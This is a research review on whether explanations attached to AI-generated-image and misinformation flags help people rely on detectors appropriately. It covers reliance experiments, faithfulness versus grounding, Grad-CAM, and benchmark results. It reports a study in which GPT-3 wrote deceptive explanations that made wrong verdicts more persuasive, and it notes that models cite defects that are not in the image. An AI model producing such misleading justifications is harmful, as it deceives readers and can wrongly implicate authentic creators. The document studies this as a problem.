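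These results conflict less than they seem to, because Seo and colleagues asked about trust in the system, whereas Drolsbach and colleagues asked about each fact-check. A chart with three scores shows readers how crude a system's method is, so trusting it less may be sensible. A note with links gives them something to check, and *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports that people find notes more helpful when they cite unbiased sources. Detail can also lower trust in the content itself. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites research in which detailed disclosures of AI use in news articles made readers check sources more but trust the article less, even though they said they preferred the detail. In LeeYouk's own study, 15 viewers liked having records of how creators had used AI, but the records did not consistently make them trust what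 the pictures showed.

Explanations also risk reinforcing a falsehood, because they usually have to restate it to correct it. Repeated exposure can strengthen belief in a false claim, according to the review *Belief in False Information* (2026). *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes the continued influence effect, in which people keep drawing inferences from misinformation even after a well-designed correction. Bare labels have this problem too. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which people who had seen false headlines marked "Disputed" later found the same headlines more accurate when they saw them without the mark.

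Any flag that leaves a post visible therefore risks making the falsehood familiar, and an explanation could add to that risk. In the experiment by Ruffin and colleagues, none of the seven explanations significantly increased agreement with the false message, and all seven estimates were in the direction of less agreement. But those participants could still see the explanation when they answered. Participants in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues answered from memory, though within the same session. If people forget the correction sooner than the picture, explanations could seem to work better in these experiments than they would a month later.

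The emotional harms are harder to dismiss. Readers felt worse about Biden and Varney, and *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) found that replies became more outraged once a note appeared on a misleading post. Some of that anger may be fair if readers direct it at whoever posted the falsehood. But the people in a doctored photograph have done nothing to deserve it, and an explanation that highlights the insult risks making readers think even less of them.

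Ruffin and colleagues suggest showing the original photograph instead, with a line saying that the post contained an altered version. That would give readers the correct information without displaying the fake again. But in their experiment, people who saw the original had never seen the altered version, so this method remains untested as a correction. The method also requires an original. For a picture generated entirely by AI, such as the one of Tyson with the flag, the nearest substitute would be a real photograph from the same event.

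## Whether explanations help people notice wrong flags

In most experiments on explained warnings, every flag was correct, so readers who believed them all were always right. Real detectors also flag authentic content, and an explanation that makes flags more convincing in general will make the wrong ones more convincing too. Appropriate reliance requires readers, moderators and teachers to avoid both following wrong flags (over-reliance) and rejecting correct ones (under-reliance).

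| | Person follows the system | Person rejects the system |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

On a yes-or-no question, the cases in the two "appropriate" cells add up to the person's accuracy, so accuracy can improve while one of those cells gets worse. In a made-up example, a detector judges 100 images and gets about 80 right. People see either its verdict alone or the verdict with an explanation.

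| | Verdict alone | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the detector when it is right (80 images) | 60 | 72 |
| Reject the detector when it is wrong (20 images) | 10 | 5 |
| Correct answers out of 100 | 70 | 77 |

The explanation raises accuracy by seven points but halves the number of errors people catch. People would score even higher, with 80 correct answers, if they copied the detector without looking at the images.

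Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how often the detector is right. Let *p* be the share of its verdicts that are right, *f* the rate at which people follow right verdicts and *r* the rate at which they reject wrong ones. Then

accuracy = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Here the explanation raises *f* from 0.75 to 0.90 and lowers *r* from 0.50 to 0.25, so it improves accuracy only if *p* is above 62.5 percent. On the imaginary platform where 48 percent of flags were correct, the same explanation would lower accuracy on flagged posts from 62 to 56 percent. An explanation can therefore improve accuracy in an experiment where most flags are correct but reduce it on a platform where synthetic content is rare.

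*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that a table like the first one judges people by hindsight. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time alone and follows a system that is right 99.999 percent of the time counts as over-relying whenever the system errs. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if people follow the system whenever it is more likely than they are to be right. That is a fairer way to judge readers, but a wrong flag harms a photographer even if readers were sensible to believe it, so experiments still need to count how many wrong flags people reject.

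### Wrong advice with a reason attached

*Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) is the experiment closest to looking at a flagged picture. A representative sample of 381 UK residents judged face images with the help of an AI deepfake detector. Visual explanations made people more accurate and more trusting of the detector, but no better at judging when to rely on it. People who saw explanations often followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

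Accuracy can rise in this way if explanations increase agreement with right advice more than they reduce resistance to wrong advice, as in the made-up example. Explanations might also direct people to a part of the face, which people then judge for themselves. Few studies of deepfakes have measured reliance. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a November study of whether practice and feedback help people spot fake videos, still lists explanations and appropriate reliance as subjects for future research.

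In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) showed 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists eight news items from fact-checking sites, each with a truthfulness score from a simulated AI system. They set the system to score one true item as fake and one fake item as true. Participants judged each item before and after seeing the system's output. One group saw only the score. A second group also saw highlighted claims and emotional language, along with a readability rating, and a third saw the score with a written explanation.

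With the system's help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73 to 82 percent, above the system's own 75 percent. Journalists' accuracy barely changed, from 88 to 89 percent. But on the two mislabelled items, both groups became less accurate after seeing the system's output, although journalists followed the wrong scores less than crowdworkers did.

How much the explanations contributed to this is less clear, because the 82 percent covers all three groups of crowdworkers, including those who saw only a score. The results for the mislabelled items also combine the groups. Crowdworkers who read written explanations did not score significantly below journalists, but only seven to ten journalists saw each version, so the comparison could have detected only a large gap. The written explanations also came from human fact-checkers' work, and an automated system may not write explanations as good.

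In *Beyond Transparency*, a later paper on the same experiment, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic, concluding that explanations do not consistently improve performance and can cause overconfidence. The two papers count as one study because both report 600 recruits, 167 exclusions and the same three versions of the system. Accuracy tended to be highest among participants who saw written explanations, but it also varied most in that group. Participants found the versions with explanations more useful and easier to understand. In open comments, 20.3 percent of those who saw only the score asked how the system had reached it, compared with 10.0 and 8.3 percent in the other two groups.

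*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested what an explanation adds to a wrong verdict. In the study, 589 Americans rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. One group saw only the verdicts, while the other also saw reasons written by GPT-3, a language model that could argue for either side. For a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza", the misleading reason described a bus tour the organisation was supposedly planning.

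According to the researchers' statistical model, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Wrong advice shifted belief most for true headlines marked false, which are the nearest equivalent to authentic posts with a wrong flag. The model treated all 11,780 ratings as independent although each person gave 20, so the reported p-values probably overstate how certain the results are.

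Danry and colleagues also found that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than correct ones did. This could be because ratings had more room to move in the wrong direction, rather than because falsehoods are more persuasive. For example, someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after a correct explanation, but down by three after a wrong one. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without explanations avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence that reasons make errors harder to notice.

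People who scored well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly harder to mislead. When the system labeled a false headline true, its explanation was less persuasive if it didn't logically support the verdict. Bad logic made no significant difference when the system labeled a true headline false.

Even the people who prepare such tests can get the facts wrong. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes an additional trivia task. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and its example of a deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange so that searchers can see it after a crash. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange, so a participant who knew this would have been right to accept the "deceptive" explanation. The error doesn't affect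 the results for headlines.

### Evidence without a verdict

A system could also show people evidence and leave the verdict to them. An early tool for text did this, and Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads the text up to a given word and ranks every word in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.
2. The tool looks up the rank of the word that actually comes next.
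3. It colours that word green if it was among the model's top 10 guesses, yellow if it was in the top 100, red if it was in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise.

Text generators at the time mostly chose likely words, so their output was largely green and yellow. Human writers chose words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often, so their text had more red and purple.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested the tool on 35 students in a university course on language processing. The students judged five texts without colours, took a short tutorial and then judged five texts with colours. Their accuracy rose from 54.2 to 72.3 percent. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so calling every text fake would have scored 60 percent, which is higher than the students scored without the colours.

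Everyone did the two rounds in the same order, so practice and the tutorial could account for part of the gain. Also, no group saw a detector's verdict instead of the colours. Still, the result gave good reason to think people could use statistical evidence if a tool made it visible.

The evidence itself now looks weaker. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces benchmark results for GLTR as an automatic detector. It wrongly flagged 99.3 percent of human-written texts at a threshold of 0.5, 21.0 percent at 0.75 and 0.05 percent at 0.95. Human writing can evidently look very predictable, and readers can't judge from the colours alone how much green suggests that a text is AI-generated.

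The problem is clearest with famous texts. In 2023 several news outlets reported that detectors had flagged the US Constitution as AI-generated, as *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) recounts. The Constitution appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model can predict most of its words, and a tool like GLTR would presumably colour it green, which marks predictable words. The colours would accurately record the model's predictions, but a reader who relied on them would still wrongly conclude that AI wrote the text.

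Some readers have become very good at spotting machine-written text without a tool. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), a group of experienced users misjudged only one of 300 articles, even though some came from tools meant to disguise AI writing. People who rarely used language models were poor at the task and overconfident. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a human and one by GPT-4o. People who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most sure, and telling them after each answer whether they were right largely fixed this. Readers on a platform seldom get such feedback, so someone who accepts a wrong flag may never find out.

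*Show, Don't TELL* presents a newer detector that explains its verdicts in readable language so users can "make their own call". Readable reasons are easier to use than coloured words, but a reader can understand a reason and still be unable to tell whether the verdict is right.

### Reasons that let a person check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the system's answer. In their main example, a system reports that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The person can then accept the correct paths and solve only the mazes where the system failed, so the system can be useful even if it is less accurate than the person.

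Most explanations don't work like this. In another of their examples, a system wrongly classifies a negative film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it, which praise the special effects. The reviewer does praise the effects but goes on to say that the film was terrible, so someone who reads only the highlights can't spot the mistake. Highlighting works much better for a question like "Where was Albert Einstein born?", because one sentence from a trusted source settles it.

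To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether people working with a system that gave explanations did better than either the people or the system alone.

| Did the explanation let people check the answer? | Results | Team beat both person and system |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people did just as well in this respect when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known, when it is easy to classify an explanation that helped people as one they could check. In a fairer test, someone would classify the explanations before the experiments.

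The thesis explains why people in the studies above did not reliably catch errors. People have no cause to reject a wrong verdict that comes with a plausible reason, and they may mistakenly reject a right verdict if the reason given for it is bad. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters less whether an explanation reports the system's actual reasoning.

### Three reasons compared

If a flag on a photograph gives only "texture irregularities" as its reason, a reader has almost nothing to check, and the flag is in practice no more useful than a verdict alone. The phrase doesn't specify which part of the picture is irregular or what a regular texture would look like. Skin, fabric and compressed backgrounds look uneven in many authentic photographs, so a reader who zooms in will probably find something that fits, even if the flag is wrong.

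Adding a heatmap would show readers where to look, but not how to judge what is there. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments with such visual explanations. In one, the explanations made people more confident without consistently helping them tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones. In another, they made people about 10 percent less accurate at predicting what the system would do.

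"Six fingers on the left hand" is a much better reason because anyone can count the fingers. If the hand has five, the stated reason is false and the reader should put less weight on the flag, but the picture could still be AI-generated. Fok and Weld make the same point about mazes. A path that crosses a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out.

If the hand does have six fingers, the flag's reason is correct, but the photograph could still be real. The extra finger may belong to someone behind, or the person may have been born with six. A second photograph of the same person would help, much as earlier pictures of Mike Tyson showed that a tattoo was missing. Without one, the reader has to know how often real photographs seem to show six fingers, and few people do.

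A flag's explanation is easiest for readers to check when it includes the original photograph. With the doctored picture of a gun-control campaigner, for example, a reader who has the original can see the edit without knowing what AI images look like. The original also makes a wrong flag easier to notice. If the two pictures differ only in brightness and cropping, the reader can see that nothing important was changed.

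The reader still has to check that the pictures show the same moment, and comparing photographs is harder than it sounds. Wazzan and colleagues asked people to identify hotels from pictures of rooms, using a search tool that returned similar images. Some could also open heatmaps showing which areas had made two images seem alike. The heatmaps changed neither accuracy nor confidence among the 45 people in the analysis. In one pair of images, the heatmap highlighted decorative cloths across the two beds that looked alike at first glance but had different stripes. The lamps also differed, but the heatmap did not highlight that area.

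Readers may also overestimate what an original shows. It can prove that someone altered a picture, but not that they used AI, so it supports the label "Altered" better than "AI-generated". It refutes the post's claim only if the claim depends on the part that changed, or if the original's date or location contradicts the caption.

### The effort of checking

A reason that people can check will not help those who don't check it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues that treat over-reliance as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In those studies, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more often when accuracy earned a higher reward.

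These findings support Fok and Weld's argument but limit where it applies. Tracing a path helps because it takes less effort than solving the maze. Counting the fingers in a picture also takes little effort, but people can easily scroll past instead, and most lose nothing by being wrong about a stranger's picture. In the hotel experiment, seven of the 27 people who could open the heatmaps never did, although they had no time limit and nothing else to do. The researchers left those seven out of the analysis, so its results apply to people who were willing to look. Moderators deciding whether to remove a post and teachers deciding whether to accuse a student have more reason to check.

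Readers can notice a wrong flag on a public post even if most of them don't check it. If the flag says a hand has the wrong number of fingers, one reader can count five and say so in a reply, and others can quickly confirm it. A reason like "texture irregularities" doesn't give that reader anything specific to report.

Showing the system's certainty takes even less effort to use. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, found that this significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the system's correctness, while written and visual explanations did not. For flags, it would work only if detectors were less certain when they were wrong. The detector that Sagar and colleagues tested on a smoothly swapped face was confident but wrong. Showing a high percentage beside its verdict would have made the mistake more convincing.

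### Oddities in real photographs

A reader who checks the reason given for a wrong flag can also find that it is accurate. Authentic photographs contain blurred hands, strange shadows and unreadable signs. A system that has to explain every flag can search an authentic picture until it finds one of them. The reader sees that the oddity is there and becomes more confident in the wrong verdict.

Some made-up numbers show how often this could happen. Suppose the system looks for 20 kinds of defect, each of which appears by chance in 3 percent of authentic photographs, independently of the others. The chance that a wrongly flagged photograph contains at least one is

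1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46

Nearly half of the wrong flags would therefore give a reason that readers could check and find true. If 80 percent of correctly flagged pictures also contained at least one such defect, finding one would be weak evidence that a flag is correct. On the platform where 48 percent of flags are correct, it would raise the chance of a correct flag to only 62 percent.

The system could instead cite only defects that are very rare in authentic photographs. If each of the 20 kinds of defect appeared in one authentic photograph in 1,000, only 2 percent of wrong flags would come with a confirmable reason. If 40 percent of correctly flagged pictures had one of these rarer defects, a flag that cited one would be correct about 95 percent of the time, but the other 60 percent of correct flags would give no reason.

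## Whether the stated reason is the detector's real reason

If a system flags a picture first and then searches it for something odd, the oddity it cites may have played no part in the decision. Readers can't tell this from the flag. "The left hand has six fingers" sounds like the detector's reason for a high score, but another model may have spotted the extra finger afterwards.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A third quality, grounding, depends on whether the things an explanation describes are actually in the image.

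An explanation can have any two of these without the third. Suppose detectors flag a picture of a man holding a pen outside a shop. The lettering on the shop sign is garbled, the man's hand has five fingers, and a faint regular pattern covers the whole image.

| What raised the score | Explanation | Faithful | Plausible | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faint pattern | "The letters on the sign are garbled" | No | Yes | Yes |
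| The faint pattern | "The frequency spectrum has regularly spaced peaks" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pen that the detector counted as a finger | "The hand has six fingers" | Yes | Yes | No |

The second explanation convinces few people, because most have no idea what a normal spectrum looks like. The third convinces anyone who doesn't count.

A reader can sometimes check whether a reason is grounded by looking at the picture, but neither the picture nor the text shows whether it is faithful, meaning that the detector actually relied on it. Testing this requires access to the detector, and the tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

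### How systems produce explanations

Most work on explaining deepfake detectors relies on heatmaps, and the usual method is Grad-CAM. It applies to convolutional networks, which represent a picture as a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each map records how strongly one learned feature, such as a certain kind of edge, appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM turns these maps into a heatmap in five steps:

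1. The detector processes the picture and produces a fake score, *s*.
2. Grad-CAM calculates a gradient for every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer. The gradient is how much *s* would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each map, which gives feature *k* a single weight, αₖ.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero.
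5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the picture and colours it.

If Aₖ(*i*, *j*) is the strength of feature *k* at position (*i*, *j*), then

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(*i*, *j*))

The heatmap comes from the detector's own calculations, but the averaging in step 3 can make it unfaithful. Suppose a feature is equally strong on a hand and on a wall, but it raises the score on the hand and has no effect on the wall. Averaging gives the feature the same weight in both places, so the heatmap highlights the wall as brightly as the hand. A coarse grid also can't show a fine pattern that covers the whole image. *Explaining Without Forgetting* (Apostolidis, 2026) points out that even an accurate heatmap shows where a detector responds but not why.

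Written reasons usually come from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. In the simplest arrangement, a detector gives the verdict and a separate language model receives the picture and justifies the verdict. That justification may not match the detector's real reason, because the second model gets no information about what raised the detector's score. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that any added component that learns from example explanations learns to write plausible text, with no guarantee that the text reflects the real reasons for a decision.

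Using one model for both detection and explanation doesn't solve the problem. *SPARED* (2026) warns that a detector trained to reproduce fixed explanations can succeed by imitating their phrasing without locating the evidence. When *Omni-Fake* (2026) removed the part of training that rewarded good explanations, the explanations became much worse but detection hardly changed, so the verdicts evidently didn't depend on the quality of the reasons. Apostolidis instead connects a language model to an existing detector, so that the explanation can at least draw on what the detector registered. These explanations outperformed those of rival methods on a set of questions about fake faces, which shows that they were good answers but not that they reported the basis for the detector's verdict.

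A third design makes the reasons part of the decision. Tsoumplekas, Vanian and colleagues (2026), in *DF-CBM*, built a detector of manipulated faces that decides through six named concepts. They had a language model extract short concepts, such as eye artifacts and mouth distortions, from written descriptions of fakes. They then merged concepts with the same meaning and dropped any with fewer than 750 training examples. For each concept, the detector concentrates on the parts of the face where that defect could appear, and it outputs a value from 0 to 1. The final step uses only those six values:

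fake score = *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₆*c*₆

Here *c* is the value for a concept, *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. In a made-up example, *b* is −2, "mouth distortion" contributes 2.7, "eye artifact" contributes 0.8 and the rest contribute nothing. The total is 1.5, which gives an 82 percent probability that the face is fake. Without the mouth distortion, the total would be −1.2 and the probability 23 percent, so the verdict depends on the mouth distortion.

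These contributions are guaranteed to reflect the detector's actual computation, but only in the last step. A value named "mouth distortion" may respond to something else around the mouth. When Tsoumplekas and colleagues compared the concept values with annotations, balanced accuracy averaged 67.5 percent, where guessing would score 50. Some of the errors may be in the annotations, which can omit real defects.

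The design also seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random authentic picture, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On eight manipulation methods absent from its training, DF-CBM averaged 0.897, compared with 0.978 for the best conventional detector. Tsoumplekas and colleagues attribute the gap to requiring the detector to decide through concepts. But when they removed that requirement from their own detector, its average fell to 0.884, so most of the gap probably comes from other differences between the detectors.

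Researchers can also look for concepts inside a detector that wasn't designed to use them. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) broke one layer of an existing detector into 16 components. To test these components, they took the detector's internal representation of one picture and replaced its component values with those of another picture. The verdict then matched the second picture's verdict in 87.3 percent of cases, which is good evidence that the detector uses these components.

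The names are again less certain, because the researchers chose them afterwards by looking at which pictures and parts of the face activated each component. The component that best matched the nose overlapped with it on only 19 percent of the area the two covered together. Four of the 16 components had almost no effect on the verdict, so finding a concept in a picture doesn't show that it affected the verdict.

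### Removing the cited region

A direct way to test a stated reason is to remove the evidence it cites and run the detector again. If a flag cites the hand, a researcher can cover the hand and measure how far the score falls:

effect of a region = score for the whole picture − score without the region

The researcher also removes another region of the same shape for comparison, because a grey square or a repainted patch is itself a kind of manipulation and could change the score wherever it appears. The explanation passes if removing the cited region changes the score clearly more than removing the other one.

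Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, ran this test on a vision-language model they had trained to recognise photographs altered by Nano-Banana, a Google image editor. The model first lists visible evidence, with a box around each region it mentions, and then gives its verdict. The researchers took pictures the model had called edited, filled in one region with new content, saved the file again and asked for another verdict.

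| Change to the picture | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Saved again, nothing removed | 16.7% |
| Random region removed | 36.9% |
| Cited region removed | 76.6% |

On authentic photographs that the model had wrongly flagged, removing the cited region changed 67.6 percent of verdicts, while removing a random region changed 36.6 percent. The model did rely on the regions it cited, so its reasons were faithful, but they were not grounded, because nobody had edited those regions. A model whose verdicts change so often when a random region is removed is not very dependable.

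Whether the model cited a region may have mattered more than what it wrote about it. In its training examples, explanations of edited pictures always included boxes and explanations of authentic ones never did. When the model's first claim cited a box, the verdict was "edited" 96.5 percent of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it the reasoning for a different picture, its verdict followed that reasoning every time.

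Making the verdict depend on the reasons also made detection much less accurate. The model's AUC was 0.531, barely better than guessing, while the same base model reached 0.931 when the researchers trained it to give only a verdict and boxes. Putting the verdict first and giving it more weight in training recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising the AUC to 0.872 with explanations included. But the model then wrote its explanation after the verdict, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict.

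Another of their experiments shows that an explanation can point to the real edit and still be unfaithful. The researchers made several versions of 630 edited photographs and processed them all identically. In one version, they kept the editor's output but restored the original content where the edit had been. In another, they pasted only the edited patch into the untouched original. A control version instead used a patch from a resized and compressed copy of the original, to check whether the seam alone was detectable. The table shows the AUC of three detectors trained on Nano-Banana's edits when distinguishing each version from the original photograph.

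| Detector | Full edit | Edit undone | Edited patch only | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.964 | 0.824 | 0.719 | 0.490 |
| MVSS-Net | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.921 | 0.507 |
| The researchers' verdict-and-boxes model | 0.880 | 0.699 | 0.638 | 0.532 |

All three detectors detected the version with the edit undone more easily than the version with only the edit, so they were responding mainly to a trace that the editor leaves across the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues haven't established whether that trace is Google's invisible watermark, a side effect of regenerating the picture, or both. If someone used the editor to remove a road sign, a flag from one of these detectors might cite the patch where the sign had been. That patch would have been edited, but the edit wouldn't be the main reason the detector's score rose.

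The removal test can miss evidence that the detector relies on. If garbled letters and a malformed hand are each enough to trigger a flag, removing only one leaves the score high, so both seem irrelevant. A trace spread across the whole image can also survive the removal of any one region. *EviDet* (2026) tries to build the test into the detector. It accepts a part of the picture as evidence only if the classifier uses that part in its calculation and changing it shifts the fake score. Ordinary attention maps and heatmaps don't meet both conditions, so they are excluded. The system then bases its written explanation on a map of the accepted evidence.

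### Why scores near 1 hide effects

Comparing falls in probability can make a confident detector's explanations look worse than they are. Suppose that removing the hand lowers a score from 0.999 to 0.99. The fall is only 0.009, which looks negligible. But the odds that the picture is fake, as the detector scores them, drop from 999 to 1 to 99 to 1, about a tenfold change. A logarithmic scale shows this better:

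log-odds = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

When the detector's score falls from 0.999 to 0.99, its log-odds fall from 6.91 to 4.60, a drop of about 2.3. A fall from 0.60 to 0.13 is also a drop of about 2.3 in log-odds, although the change in probability is about 50 times as large. In probability terms, evidence of the same weight therefore seems trivial in the first case and decisive in the second.

This distorts comparisons between detectors, because good detectors tend to score fakes close to 1. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found that an initial analysis of this kind ranked explanations in the opposite order to every other measure. Biswas then switched to ranks:

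1. Divide the picture into an 8 × 8 grid of patches.
2. Record how important the Grad-CAM heatmap makes each patch.
3. Remove each patch on its own and record the change in the fake score.
4. Rank the 64 patches by importance and by effect, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose there are four patches instead of 64. The heatmap ranks them hand, sign, face, wall, while ranking them by the effect of removing each one gives sign, hand, face, wall. Only the top two are swapped, so the rank correlation is 0.8. For heatmaps unrelated to the decision, the correlation would average about zero. Within one picture, the effects have the same order whether measured in probability or log-odds, so a starting score near 1 doesn't distort the result.

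### Heatmaps on unfamiliar generators

Biswas applied the rank test to fakes from 20 generators and found a correlation of 0.94 between the detector's AUC on each generator and the faithfulness of its heatmaps. When detection was good, the heatmaps highlighted the patches that moved the score, but when it was close to guessing, the highlights had no relation to those patches.

A heatmap for a picture from an unfamiliar generator may have nothing to do with why the detector flagged it, yet it will look as precise as any other. A platform's explanations would be least reliable for the fakes its detector handles worst, and people would have no warning of this.

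Even an older generator can be unfamiliar to a detector. Biswas used detectors trained on face swaps, and the main one scored 0.943 on BlendFace, a face-swapping method from 2023, but 0.433 on PixArt, a generator from the same year that creates entire faces. After adjusting for how well the detector recognised each generator, Biswas found no significant link between a generator's age and the reliability of the scores.

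An operator may be able to spot the problem without knowing which pictures are fake. When a detector can't judge a batch of pictures reliably, its scores tend to be less decisive. Biswas found that a measure of this effect identified the generators with unreliable scores almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). A platform could stop showing heatmaps for such batches. But it would need many pictures from one source, and the signal was much weaker on one of the three detectors tested.

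The heatmap finding covers only two convolutional detectors. Biswas didn't scramble the detectors' internal weights to see whether the heatmaps changed, which is a standard test of whether heatmaps reflect what a network has learned. And the correlation is between averages for whole generators, so it can't show whether the heatmap for one flagged picture is faithful. A poor detector can still give faithful reasons if it has to derive its verdict from them. The model trained by Nguyen and colleagues did so, though its accuracy was close to chance.

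### Whether the cited evidence is in the picture

Language models can describe defects that don't exist. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites two studies in which models confidently gave false descriptions, such as reporting a distortion that nobody could find in the image. To measure how often this happens, researchers need images in which they already know what changed.

*XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of a million images, 470,000 of them authentic and 530,000 manipulated by 12 AI systems. The researchers gave each system a photograph and an editing instruction, then used other models to check that the intended change had appeared without larger unintended ones. They discarded more than half of the results. A language model, given the original, the instruction and a list of the differences, then wrote a reference explanation for each fake.

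To score a system's explanation, a language model extracts the objects and the visual evidence it mentions, and compares them with the reference. Precision, *P*, is the share of the system's items that the reference supports. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference's items that the system covers. The score combines them:

score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

EntityScore takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for objects and regions, and EvidenceScore does the same for visual evidence. If a system makes five claims, and two of them match two of the reference's four, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and the score is 0.44.

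The table shows how three models did on AI systems represented in the training data and on others that were not. Only the first two models had trained on XPlainVerse. Wording similarity measures how closely the explanation matches the reference in overall meaning.

| Model | Detection F1, familiar → unfamiliar | EvidenceScore | Wording similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.96 → 0.25 | 0.36 → 0.20 | 0.70 → 0.64 |
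| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.94 → 0.33 | 0.37 → 0.22 | 0.70 → 0.65 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.63 → 0.62 |

On unfamiliar fakes, the trained models produced much the same kind of text, but the evidence in it matched the reference far less often, so fluent wording gave little warning that the evidence had got worse. Some of this drop may follow directly from wrong verdicts, since a model that classifies a fake as a real photograph will cite its natural lighting instead of describing the edit.

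A public contest at the ACM Multimedia conference used the same collection. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for five finalists on 200,000 hidden test images. Detection and explanations each counted for half of the final score.

| Team | Detection F1 | EntityScore | EvidenceScore | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Sleuth | 0.942 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.761 |
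| Antvengers | 0.948 | 0.508 | 0.394 | 0.755 |
| MSUteam | 0.934 | 0.499 | 0.393 | 0.746 |
| Team1 | 0.917 | 0.516 | 0.402 | 0.738 |
| HIT VIRLAB | 0.926 | 0.447 | 0.344 | 0.725 |

Among the five finalists, better detection did not always come with better-grounded explanations. Antvengers had the best detector but came second because its explanations matched the references less well. Team1 had the weakest detector but the second-best grounding scores. With so few finalists and such small gaps between them, the results can't show how closely the two abilities are related in general.

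EvidenceScore compares an explanation with a reference text, so a true observation that the reference omits counts as an error. A score of about 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60 percent of the evidence was invented. When five annotators independently explained the same ten fakes, their agreement was only 0.50 on entities and 0.44 on evidence. The best finalist agreed with the references about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, although ten pictures are too few for a firm comparison.

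The contest also did not measure faithfulness, so a team could win even if its explanations had nothing to do with how its detector decided. Several teams used one model to detect fakes and another to write the explanations. HIT VIRLAB fed features from its detector into the model that wrote the text, which should make its explanations more likely to be faithful. The team had the lowest grounding scores, but one team's results aren't enough to tell whether this connection caused them.

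### What people and machines notice

People may find a detector's reasons hard to accept because detectors and people respond to different things. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to click on one or two suspicious points in AI-generated pictures and explain their choices. They combined the clicks on each of the survey's 52 pictures into a human heatmap and compared it with heatmaps from 16 explanation methods applied to four detectors. They measured the overlap by cosine similarity, which is 0 for heatmaps with nothing in common and 1 for identical patterns.

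They also sorted the clicks by the reason people gave. The table shows some of the best average similarities for any combination of method and detector.

| Reason people gave | Best similarity |
|---|---|
| A famous person behaving out of character | 0.43 |
| Texture and details | 0.38 |
| Shape, appearance or anatomy | 0.38 |
| Perspective, lighting or reflections | 0.29 |
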